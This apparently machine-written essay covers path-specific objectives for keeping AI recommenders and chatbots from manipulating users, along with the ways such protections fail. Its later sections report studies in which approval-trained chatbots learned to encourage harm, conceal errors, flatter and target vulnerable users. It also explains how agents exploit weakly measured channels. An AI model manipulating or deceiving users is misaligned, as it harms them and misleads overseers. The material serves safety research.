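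Suppose that 80% of users hold some opinion after seeing a persuasive post, compared with 20% after a plain post. Holding the opinion adds 0.3 clicks, and the persuasive post itself reduces clicks by 0.05. In a yes-or-no survey about the opinion, 10% of people give the wrong answer whichever post they saw. Among users who say they don't hold the opinion, 31% of those who saw the persuasive post actually hold it, compared with 3% of those who saw the plain post. These misreported opinions raise clicks more in the first group, but both groups gave the same survey answer, so the model attributes the extra clicks to the post. It estimates a direct effect of about +0.03, when the true effect is −0.05. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2012), in *Analytic Results on the Bias Due to Nondifferential Misclassification*, prove a general result about the direction of the bias for binary mediators measured in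 this way.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the bias, and the bias cannot be detected from how well the model fits. According to *The trouble with triples*, a paper on mediation analysis in genetics, data from any causal structure among three variables are consistent with a partly direct, partly mediated effect once measurement error is allowed for. A post that affects clicks only by changing opinions can therefore appear to affect them directly as well.

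Medical researchers have reason to be wary of this inference. In *Quantification of Bias in Direct Effects Estimates*, le Cessie, Debeij and colleagues (2012) studied whether blood group affects the risk of venous thrombosis through factor VIII, a clotting protein, and found that measurement error could have strongly biased the estimated direct effect of blood group. Their formulas are for researchers who find a leftover association after adjusting for a mediator and want to consider other explanations before calling it a direct effect. An agent trained on the leftover association treats it as a direct effect without considering those explanations.

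### When the model has several signals

A real recommender sees more than one sign of a user's opinions, such as survey answers, searches and the accounts they follow. These signals are proxies, and they can make matters worse. Suppose that the model also uses a signal $K$, which equals $Z$ plus an independent error of the same size as the survey's. $K$ has no effect of its own on utility. The best estimate of the opinion now gives equal weight $w$ to the survey and to $K$, where

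$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_Z)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_Z) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If the designer holds only the survey answer at its baseline, $K$ still rises by $\alpha$ when the agent manipulates the user, and the action scores $\tau + \alpha\beta(1-w)$. With a reliability of 0.9, $w$ is about 0.47 and the score is +0.16. The agent rejected the manipulative action when the survey was the model's only signal, and chooses it now that the model has better information.

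As the error shrinks to zero, $w$ approaches one half. With no error, the two signals are identical and the data no longer determine how the model should divide the credit between them, as in the mace example. Both failures occur because the model can learn about the protected state from something the designer hasn't protected.

Holding both signals at their baselines gives $\tau + \alpha\beta(1-2w)$, which is −0.07 at a reliability of 0.9 and −0.01 at 0.7. The agent therefore rejects the manipulative action in both cases, including the one where a single survey was not enough. So a designer does better to treat every good indicator of an opinion as a measurement of it and protect them all. The drawback, as with gameplay knowledge, is that some of those indicators will also carry effects the designer wants the agent to pursue.

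### Correcting for the error

If the designer knows $\lambda$, the bias can be undone. Valeri's correction for the linear case divides the fitted coefficient on the measured mediator by $\lambda$, then subtracts the credit that had leaked into the direct effect. At a reliability of 0.7, the fit gives the action +0.05 and the measured opinion 0.35. The corrected score is

$$0.05 - \frac{0.35 \times (1 - 0.7)}{0.7} \times 1 = -0.10,$$

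which is the true value of $\tau$. The final factor of 1 is $\alpha$, which random error in $Z^*$ does not bias.

The correction is sensitive to the assumed reliability. A designer who thinks the survey's reliability is 0.9 when it is really 0.7 gets a corrected score of +0.01, and the agent still manipulates. To prevent this in the example, the designer has to assume a value below 0.875. Assuming too low a value would be the safer mistake, though it would also take away credit the agent had earned without manipulation.

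When researchers don't know the reliability, Valeri recommends repeating the analysis across a range of values. She does this for a study of how much genetic variants affect lung cancer risk through smoking, measured by participants' self-reported average cigarettes per day.

The linear model also fits clicks badly. Valeri finds that when the outcome is binary and the treatment changes how much the mediator matters, the bias generally has no exact formula, and that such interactions can raise or lower the estimated direct effect. A post might interact with an opinion in this way if it appealed only to people who already agreed with it.

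*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* lists survey measures of attitudes and beliefs among the variables that researchers can estimate only indirectly. A single reliability figure for opinions would not settle whether an agent is safe, because $\lambda$ depends on the question, the people answering it and what the agent has done to them. $\lambda$ is also lower than the reliability usually reported for a whole population, because that figure counts differences between people who received different actions as real variation. If half of users receive the manipulative action and their opinions otherwise have a variance of 1, a survey with an overall reliability of 0.8 has a $\lambda$ of only 0.76, below the threshold in the example.

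A designer can estimate $\lambda$ by taking users who received the same action, asking each of them about the same opinion twice, and correlating the two sets of answers. This works if the errors on the two occasions are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the correlation will be too high and the designer will overestimate the reliability, which is less safe than underestimating it.

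The formula also assumes that the action does not affect the error. People may not notice that their views have changed, or may not want to admit it. If the manipulative action makes users report 0.2 less change than has occurred, its score rises by a further $0.2\beta\lambda$. At a reliability of 0.9, this increase is 0.09, which changes the score from −0.05 to +0.04.

An agent with several ways to influence people will also tend to use the one whose effect the designer measures worst. Suppose that one post shifts an opinion that the survey measures with a reliability of 0.9, and another shifts a different opinion that it measures with a reliability of 0.6. Both posts have the same $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\tau$ as before. The first post scores −0.05 and the second scores +0.10, so the agent shows the second.

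## When the agent's world model uses different variables

Even a designer who could measure opinions perfectly would have to hold them fixed when scoring an action. This is easy in a hand-written simulator, where opinion has its own variable that the designer can overwrite. The internal variables of a model learned from data come from training and may not include opinion. If they don't, the designer has to translate "hold opinion at its baseline" into the variables the model does have, and different translations can give the same action different scores.

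### One protected value, three states

Suppose a designer protects a variable $O$, which is 1 if a user's opinion has changed and 0 otherwise. The learned model instead tracks whether the user trusts a source, $T$, and whether a topic is on the user's mind, $L$. The opinion has changed exactly when both are 1, so $O = TL$. Three combinations of $T$ and $L$ give $O = 0$, and users click at a different rate in each.

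| Trust $T$ | Salience $L$ | Opinion changed $O$ | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

A user starts at $(T, L) = (0, 0)$, and the agent finds a post that raises only trust, moving the user to $(1, 0)$. $O$ stays at 0, so holding it at its baseline has no effect, and the score rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The agent therefore has a strong reason to influence the user's trust, even though a record of the protected variable shows no change.

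The user is also now one step away from changing their opinion. If the news has a 30% chance of making the topic salient in a given week, a trusting user has a 30% chance of changing their opinion that week, while a user without trust has no chance of doing so.

An action that raises both variables is harder to score. It takes the user to $(1, 1)$, where $O = 1$, and the designer has to put $O$ back to 0. There are several ways to do so.

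| How the designer sets $O$ to 0 | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| Restore the state under the default action, $(0, 0)$ | 0.1 |
| Undo the change in trust, giving $(0, 1)$ | 0.3 |
| Undo the change in salience, giving $(1, 0)$ | 0.6 |
| Average over logged users with $O = 0$, split 70%, 20% and 10% | 0.19 |

If the best honest post scores 0.25, the agent shows that post under the first and last methods and manipulates the user under the other two. A rule of changing as few variables as possible doesn't decide between undoing trust and undoing salience, because each changes one variable.

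The proof by Farquhar and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the state splits into a robust part and a delicate part. If $O$ were the delicate part, each of its values would combine with the same set of robust values, so $O = 0$ and $O = 1$ would cover equally many states. Here $O = 0$ covers three states and $O = 1$ covers one. The designer could add $O$ as an extra variable alongside $T$ and $L$, but then setting $O$ to 0 at $(1, 1)$ describes a user who cannot exist. Overwriting $O$ would also have no effect on clicks if they depend on $T$ and $L$ directly.

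Holding both $T$ and $L$ at their baselines would fix the example, but it would also remove the agent's reason to earn trust honestly. The designer would also first have to know that the model uses trust and salience as variables.

### The consistency condition

Research on causal abstraction asks when a coarse causal model and a detailed one describe the same system. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave a condition for this. Let $\tau$ be the function that summarises a detailed state as a coarse one, and let $\omega$ assign a coarse intervention to each intervention $i$ that the detailed model allows. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed $i$,

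$$\tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}^{do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{do(\omega(i))}.$$

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result (left) must give the same distribution as summarising the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarse model (right). Every coarse intervention must also be the image under $\omega$ of at least one detailed intervention, and $\omega$ must preserve order. This means that if one detailed intervention extends another, its coarse version must extend or equal the other's coarse version.

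Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, tightened the condition by letting $\tau$ determine $\omega$. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one when the states it permits summarise to exactly the states that the coarse one permits. In the example, $\tau$ keeps the clicks and replaces $T$ and $L$ with $O$. Setting $(T, L)$ to $(0,0)$, to $(0,1)$ or to $(1,0)$ then corresponds in every case to setting $O = 0$. The condition therefore requires

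$$P(\text{click} \mid do(O=0)) = 0.1 = 0.3 = 0.6,$$

which is impossible. Choosing $\omega$ freely, as Rubenstein and colleagues allow, doesn't help. The coarse model has only two interventions that can leave $O$ at 0 and clicks to chance, namely setting $O = 0$ and doing nothing, and there are three click rates to match.

Medical researchers made the same mistake when they treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned diets to raise or lower it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Diets could raise the total through either type, so raising total cholesterol had no single effect on heart disease. For the same reason, setting "opinion changed" to 0 has no single effect.

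A coarse variable is sound if the states it groups together have the same consequences. If the click rate had been 0.1 in all three states, $O$ would have been a good variable to protect. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in linear models, a researcher can replace a group of causes and a group of effects with their averages if every cause has the same total effect.

The coarse model can also be sound because nobody can reach the states where it would fail. If users were only ever at $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, and posts could only move them between the two, the coarse model would be sound. Beckers and Halpern give an example from physics. Their detailed model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and their coarse model has only its kinetic and potential energy. The coarse model is a valid abstraction when every intervention sets all three detailed variables together, but not when someone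 can set the mass alone.

Whether the designer's variable is sound therefore depends on what the agent can do. An opinion variable that worked for last year's recommender can fail for a newer one that has learned to raise trust separately.

A match between two models means little if it rests on few interventions. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other. The only intervention they allow is doing nothing, and each model has a single possible outcome. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) cites such examples in calling exact transformations arguably too flexible, and *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) also notes that sparse interventions weaken the connection between the levels. So a designer whose logs cover only a few kinds of post has little evidence that $O$ is the right variable.

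### Recovering the variables from data

A designer who suspects that $O$ hides finer variables might try to learn them from data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data or the model.

The difficulty is easy to see if trust and salience are continuous. Let them be independent and follow standard normal distributions, and define

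$$u = \frac{T + L}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{T - L}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent and standard normal. Any data that $T$ and $L$ could have generated could also have come from $u$ and $v$ through an adjusted function, so a model that uses $u$ and $v$ fits just as well. Locatello and colleagues show that with two or more independent hidden variables, there are infinitely many such alternatives, in which each new variable mixes all the old ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no reliable way to identify the ones with well-separated variables without labelled examples.

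Mixing variables loses no information, but it changes the effect of holding one fixed. Suppose the designer finds that $u$ correlates with trust, $T$, and protects $u$, and that clicks rise in proportion to trust alone. A post that raises $T$ by 1 raises $u$ and $v$ by 0.71 each. When $u$ is reset to its baseline, the increase in $v$ remains. Since $T = (u+v)/\sqrt 2$, the model predicts clicks as though trust had risen by 0.5. The agent therefore keeps half the reward for manipulating trust, even though every measurement is exact.

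Later work, known as causal representation learning, looks for extra information, such as data from interventions, that would single out the right variables. In 2023, Squires and colleagues studied linear models in which the hidden variables also affect one another. They showed that data from one intervention on each hidden variable are enough to recover the model. If even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well.

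Those interventions are hard to obtain with people. The designer would need some posts that affect only trust and others that affect only salience, and a post that affects only trust is the manipulation in the example. The method would also return unnamed variables, so someone would still have to work out which one is trust.

Models trained only to predict have no particular tendency to find such variables. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) describes the internal variables of models that learn from visual input as often entangled and only weakly aligned with the underlying causes. The paper adds a module that organises those variables into a causal graph, and reports that models with the module generalise better and make more consistent counterfactual predictions than models without it. What the module can identify depends on its training.

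### What a robust agent must have learned

A capable agent may know more than its designer about the ways its actions can affect people. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it performs well under enough changes to that environment.

The setting involves an agent with one decision and a known utility function. An experimenter intervenes on variables in the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent has to choose well without retraining. The experimenter can use local interventions, which change a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, and random mixtures of these.

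The theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't influence the environment variables that determine utility, as when a forecaster's prediction doesn't affect the weather. It further assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.

Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, the agent's optimal policies across all the changes determine both the causal graph and the joint distribution over every variable that influences utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the variance of utility but never its average. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most $\delta$, an experimenter can still recover an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The recovered graph may then omit weak causal effects.

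The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a user will click, and the topic is not salient to the user. The experimenter sets trust to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise blocks the click, so the chance of a click is $0.6p$. The agent should start guessing "click" when this chance passes one half, at $p \approx 0.83$. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate that the click rate is 0.6 when trust is 1.

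To learn the click rate without trust, the experimenter sets trust to 0 with probability $p$ and otherwise forces a click. The chance of a click is now $1 - 0.9p$, and the best guess switches from "click" to "no click" at $p = 0.56$, which gives a rate of 0.1. The two rates differ, so trust affects clicks. The experimenter can infer this arrow from the agent's guesses without looking inside the agent.

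An agent that copes with changes in users' trust has therefore learned a causal path that is missing from the designer's graph. Richens and Everitt suggest that designers could extract causal models from agents and use them in methods that require one, such as incentive analysis.

The theorem is less useful for finding variables. The answer was in terms of trust because the experimenter chose to vary trust. Someone who thought only in terms of $O$ would not have varied it. The proof requires interventions on every variable in the environment, so it can fill in arrows between variables the experimenter can already name and change.

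A recommender that changes its users also breaks the assumption that decisions don't influence the environment. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

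### What an agent with many goals must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows the agent's actions to change the environment, and it varies the agent's goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent observes. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability.

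Let $P$ be the true probability that some action leads from one given state to another. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent must commit at the start to making a certain transition happen either at most $k$ times in 100 attempts or more than $k$ times. If the transition has a probability of 0.6, a competent agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switch to "at most $k$" when $k$ is near 60, so we can infer the probability from the switching point.

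With $P = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is 0.23 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for depth 101, so agents that succeed at longer tasks must have learned more accurate models. For a rare transition with $P = 0.01$, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so an agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions with a model that omits an effect on people that occurs one time in a hundred.

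Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The error fell as goal depth increased, at about the predicted rate.

The result does not extend to myopic agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal myopic agent's policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. A recommender trained only to get the next click may therefore exploit its users without containing any extractable model of how they change.

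Pursuing many goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many environments. An agent that knows how each action changes trust and salience together can plan for any goal without knowing whether, within a single step, trust affects salience or salience affects trust. A designer deciding which of the two to protect might need to know this.

Richens and colleagues recover the environment's real dynamics in terms of states the experimenter specifies, which they distinguish from recovering the agent's own subjective model. In a variant, they assume the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, and the same algorithm then recovers that model. The experimenter still has to choose the states used to express the goals, and "opinion changed" would be a poor choice for the reason already given.

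Users' opinions and trust are also hidden from the agent, and Richens and colleagues leave open the case of hidden variables. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses this case and assumes good average performance instead of success at every goal. Its theorems use bets on what will happen after a given sequence of actions. If two histories call for opposite and fairly confident bets, an agent that performs well must distinguish them in its memory.

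In the trust example, suppose the agent bets on whether a user will click, and users at $(1,1)$ click at least 60% of the time. The agent should bet on a click whenever trust is 1 and against one whenever trust is 0. If it confused the two groups and always bet against clicks, it would be right about users at $(1,0)$ only 40% of the time instead of 60%. It therefore has to remember trust, but not salience, because salience never changes the best bet.

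The smallest sufficient memory contains only $T$. The agent's model then lacks "opinion changed", and no one can compute it from the agent's memory, because $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ look the same there. Different tests would require a different memory. If the agent also had to choose between betting on a click and entering a lottery with a 20% chance of winning, it would have to distinguish click rates of 0.1 and 0.3, so it would need to store salience too. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

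Even a complete model of this sort would not be enough to compute a path-specific objective over several steps, which requires extra assumptions. Nayebi shows that the exact probabilities of each outcome under each action do not generally determine counterfactuals that compare two actions for the same person at the same moment. Extracting the model could still show the designer an unsuspected effect of an action on a person.

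### Finding the designer's concept inside the agent

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described an early version of this problem. An agent's ontology is the set of states and entities in terms of which it models the world, and its designer may define its goal in those terms. If the agent later replaces its ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. de Blanc argued that such agents need a definite procedure for carrying the goal over. A protected variable needs one for the same reason.

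As part of its work on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center studied how to find human concepts in a learned model, a problem it called ontology identification. In its 2021 report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a model that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief places a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted footage looks normal, but the model's internal state may reflect the theft. The developers want to train a second system, called a reporter, to answer questions from that internal state.

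The developers can label answers only in cases they understand. A reporter could fit those labels either by translating the model's state into human terms or by predicting what a person would conclude from the footage. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers in training but different answers when the footage misleads people. A reporter trained on reviewers' judgements of whether a chatbot changed someone's mind could likewise learn to predict what the reviewers would conclude.

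*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) restates the problem in causal influence diagrams, using the same kind of agent as Richens and Everitt. It points out that Christiano and colleagues never specify whose hidden variables they mean, and that all the difficulties they describe arise when a variable is hidden from the developers. Trust could be such a variable, which the designer cannot see but the agent infers accurately from a user's behaviour.

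Even a perfect reporter would not be enough for the designer who protects $O$. If the designer asked whether the user's opinion had changed after the post that raises trust, the reporter would truthfully answer no. The designer would also have to ask which of the user's states matter for clicks and how the agent's actions affect them.

### Whether good models converge on shared concepts

Some researchers expect translation to become easier as models improve. Nayebi discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), according to which general pressures on learning push different models towards a shared statistical picture of reality. Some evidence supports this, since models trained on more general tasks tend to have internal representations that more closely match each other and recordings from animal and human brains.

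Nayebi proves that two agents have the same memory, up to an invertible recoding, if both perform almost perfectly on the same family of bets and neither remembers more than the bets require. Anyone who knows one agent's memory state can then work out the other's.

This is weaker than sharing variables. The pair $(u, v)$ is an invertible recoding of $(T, L)$, yet protecting $u$ removed only half the reward for manipulating trust. The condition that both agents face the same tests is also doubtful when one is a person. People distinguish a changed opinion from mere trust because the difference matters to them morally, while a recommender faces only the tests in its training.

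If convergence led a model to represent trust and salience much as people do, the designer could recognise both and protect them. But the inconsistency in $O$ would remain however well the agent's concepts matched the designer's, because it comes from how clicks depend on trust and salience.

Experiments on trained networks show that human concepts are sometimes easy to find. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity using a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations. When they edited that activity, the model's predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions unlike any in its training.

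Similar evidence exists for language models' representations of users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open-source chatbot, and changed its replies by altering those representations. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three open models to write from the perspectives of US lawmakers. Linear probes on the models' activity predicted the lawmakers' positions on a standard ideology scale, and the same probes predicted the political slant of news outlets the models imitated. Altering the activity made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative.

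The dashboard study shows that a chatbot can hold information about a user and that its replies depend on this information. The political study deals more directly with opinions, but its models were imitating public figures, not tracking how a user's views changed during a conversation. In both studies, the researchers chose the concept and supplied the labels. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of supervision can make it unclear whether a world model is in the network, in the probe or in both together.

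A probe can succeed even if the model has no variable to hold fixed. In the trust example, $O$ is 1 exactly when $T + L$ is greater than 1.5, so a linear probe could detect a changed opinion perfectly in a model that represents only trust and salience. A designer who then edited the model's activity until the probe's output was 0 might leave both variables at 0.7. No user has ever been in that state, so the model has no data on clicks there.

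## Manipulation through paths the designer approved

If a designer protected every human state, an assistant would have no reason to teach people, reassure them or earn their trust. Designers therefore deliberately leave some paths through people in the objective, such as the path through users' loyalty in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation.

An agent can still have an incentive to control a state on a path the designer approved. Suppose people who trust an assistant use it more, and more use brings more reward. The edited graph still has a directed path from the assistant's replies through trust to reward, so by the graphical test it admits an instrumental control incentive over trust. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, intention and instrumental control incentives share graphical criteria, so the same path also admits intentional influence on trust.

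The designer accepts this hoping that the agent will deserve the trust, but a causal graph can't express that condition. The arrow from replies to trust stands for a function that covers every possible reply, honest or not, so the designer can only keep it for all replies or delete it.

### A choice between accuracy and flattery

Suppose an assistant can win a user's trust by giving accurate answers or by flattering the user. Either way, the trust adds 0.5 to its reward through later use. Giving accurate answers reduces its reward by 0.3, because checking facts takes effort and users dislike some true answers, while flattery reduces it by only 0.1. The designer protects the user's political opinions, which neither kind of reply changes.

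| Reply | Reward through trust | Cost | Score if trust is approved | Score if trust is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

When the designer approves trust as a path of influence, the agent flatters the user, and every guarantee still holds. The graph is complete, the designer measures every variable exactly, and the agent has no incentive to control the user's opinions. Measuring trust more carefully wouldn't help, because both replies produce the same amount of it. Protecting trust would stop the flattery, but it would also remove the agent's reason to be accurate.

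The designer could instead split the path into trust that comes from accuracy and trust that comes from flattery, and protect only the latter. With perfect measurement, flattery then scores −0.1 and accuracy still scores 0.2, so the agent gives accurate answers.

In practice, the designer needs a test that tells the two apart. Let $m$ be the share of flattery-based trust that the test wrongly counts as earned, and $q$ the share of earned trust that it wrongly rejects. The scores are

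$$\text{flattery} = 0.5m - 0.1, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.5(1-q) - 0.3,$$

so accuracy wins only if $m + q < 0.6$. With $m = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$, accuracy scores 0.10 and flattery 0.05. With $m = 0.4$ and $q = 0.3$, accuracy scores 0.05 and flattery 0.10. A test that can't tell the two apart at all counts the same share of each as earned, and flattery wins by 0.2, which is the difference in cost.

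The test can therefore make mistakes and still work. But $m$ also depends on the agent, because training favours the flattering replies that score best, which are the ones the test misses. A designer who estimates $m$ from ordinary flattery will probably set it too low.

### Loyalty in the recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built to model two effects that people associate with filter bubbles and fake news. Users return more often to a service that shows them what they like, and they grow more interested in whatever it shows them.

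In the version Farquhar and colleagues ran, there are 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members appear, and a level of interest in each type of article, which determines how likely they are to click. At each step, a small neural network recommends articles to a sample of users. A click earns a reward of 1 and raises that user type's loyalty. Seeing an article raises users' interest in that type, whether or not they click.

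Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with a round of population-based selection every 10. Farquhar and colleagues built the path-specific objective into the selection score, protecting interests but not loyalty, and tried three baselines:

- **Fixed state:** users' interests stay at their starting values.
- **Policy baseline:** interests develop as they would under uniformly random recommendations.
- **State baseline:** each user type's favourite topic becomes slightly more preferred at every step.

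Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, but none stopped it. The policy baseline did marginally better than the others. The recommenders were about as accurate as with ordinary training, and computing the objective added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty drifted at about the same rate with every method. Even random recommendations caused some drift in preferences.

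Farquhar and colleagues also tested context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' method of moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes users easier to predict, the next learner to arrive benefits. The learner that made the change gains no advantage over its rivals, so selection is less likely to favour it. The method worked well in Krueger and colleagues' two small unit tests but not in their recommender simulation.

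The later experiment helps explain why. Context swapping reduced preference drift at first, but only because constantly changing environments slowed learning. The variety also regularised the network, keeping it from fitting the quirks of one environment too closely. This made the recommender more accurate, and preferences eventually drifted more, because an accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often and in this simulation repetition strengthens their interest. Farquhar and colleagues add that the copies of the environment diverge over time, so they stop being good stand-ins for what would have happened without the learner's influence.

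### Influence is not a measure of incentive

Users' preferences drifted less with the path-specific objective than with ordinary training, which is good evidence that selection had been rewarding recommenders for changing users' tastes. Random recommendations also cause drift, and accurate ones cause more, so the remaining drift isn't evidence that an incentive remains. Context swapping was meant to weaken the incentive, but it eventually increased drift by making recommendations more accurate. A designer who looked only at how much users changed would therefore misjudge how each method affected the incentive.

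The loyalty result confirms that the objective leaves an approved path alone. It doesn't show that the recommenders were pursuing loyalty, because every click raises loyalty regardless of the recommender's incentives. The simulation also can't show whether an agent would build loyalty by improper means. Users become loyal only by clicking on articles that interest them, so a recommender has no equivalent of flattery to discover.

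The approved path could still produce results the designer would dislike. In Krueger and colleagues' runs, the user base typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. They compare this to a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, which appears as an improvement in the recommender's performance. This can happen without changing anyone's preferences, so a designer who protected preferences but approved loyalty as a path of influence would have no safeguard against it.

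### Information and pressure in the same text

A recommender in this simulation only chooses a type of article, but a chatbot's reply can combine a fact, a compliment and a warning, and leave out something the user needed to know. All of these affect the user through the same text, so a simple graph would have one arrow from the reply to the user's beliefs.

That arrow covers both good and bad influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) follows philosophers in distinguishing rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. The difference is in how a reply changes a belief, so a designer can't separate the two by choosing which beliefs to protect.

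### Models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the main early experiment on what happens when a chatbot's reward is its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones.

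| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Replies that didn't mention the error | To claim success or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
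| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues did not use a path-specific objective, but we can work out how protecting the user's state would affect each setting.

In the therapy and political settings, the user already has the harmful wish or the extreme view. The chatbot wins approval by endorsing it, so holding the wish or view at its baseline value leaves this reward intact. In the advice setting, much of the reward comes from changing the user's decision, so holding the decision at its baseline value would remove that part.

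In the booking setting, the chatbot gains approval by making the user believe that the booking went through. A designer could remove the reward for lying by protecting that belief, but this would also remove the reward for making a real booking and truthfully reporting it, since an honest chatbot would gain approval through the same belief.

A chatbot can learn to manipulate users even when few of them are easy to exploit. In a version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

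Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about success and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the trust example, this corresponds to a rise in $m$, because the agent moved to a kind of influence that the test was worse at detecting. Adding ordinary safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Models that had learned to manipulate often showed no change on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

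The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. They argue that the result matters if a small minority of real people give feedback similarly. They also point to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found related effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks when models learn from annotators' feedback.

A more recent experiment shows that what a chatbot learns depends on how its users respond, even when the graph stays the same. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be empathetic using simulated users whose emotional state at the end of a conversation set the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers changed only the share of such users between runs, and in every run the path went from replies to feelings to reward.

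They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training with no validation-seeking users left this rate at 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised the rate by 3 to 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies.

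Asking for honesty made little difference. Averaged over six runs, the rise in endorsements was 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points among those who made no request. The model had become more likely to endorse everyone, but it could still distinguish blameless posters from those at fault, because it endorsed the blameless ones more often.

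This differs from the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the information available to the model. When they stated each user's goal during training, the model targeted validation seekers. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault users less often than the original model had. When the goal was hidden, the model could not reliably identify validation seekers and lowered its standard for endorsing all users.

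The researchers also replaced the emotion score with a rating of the conversation by a language model that had no information about the user's goal. The effect shrank but did not disappear. The model had access to the user's reactions, so its ratings may have indirectly reflected the same preference. Both this study and the one by Williams and colleagues used simulated approval for training, so it is unclear how strong the effects would be with real users.

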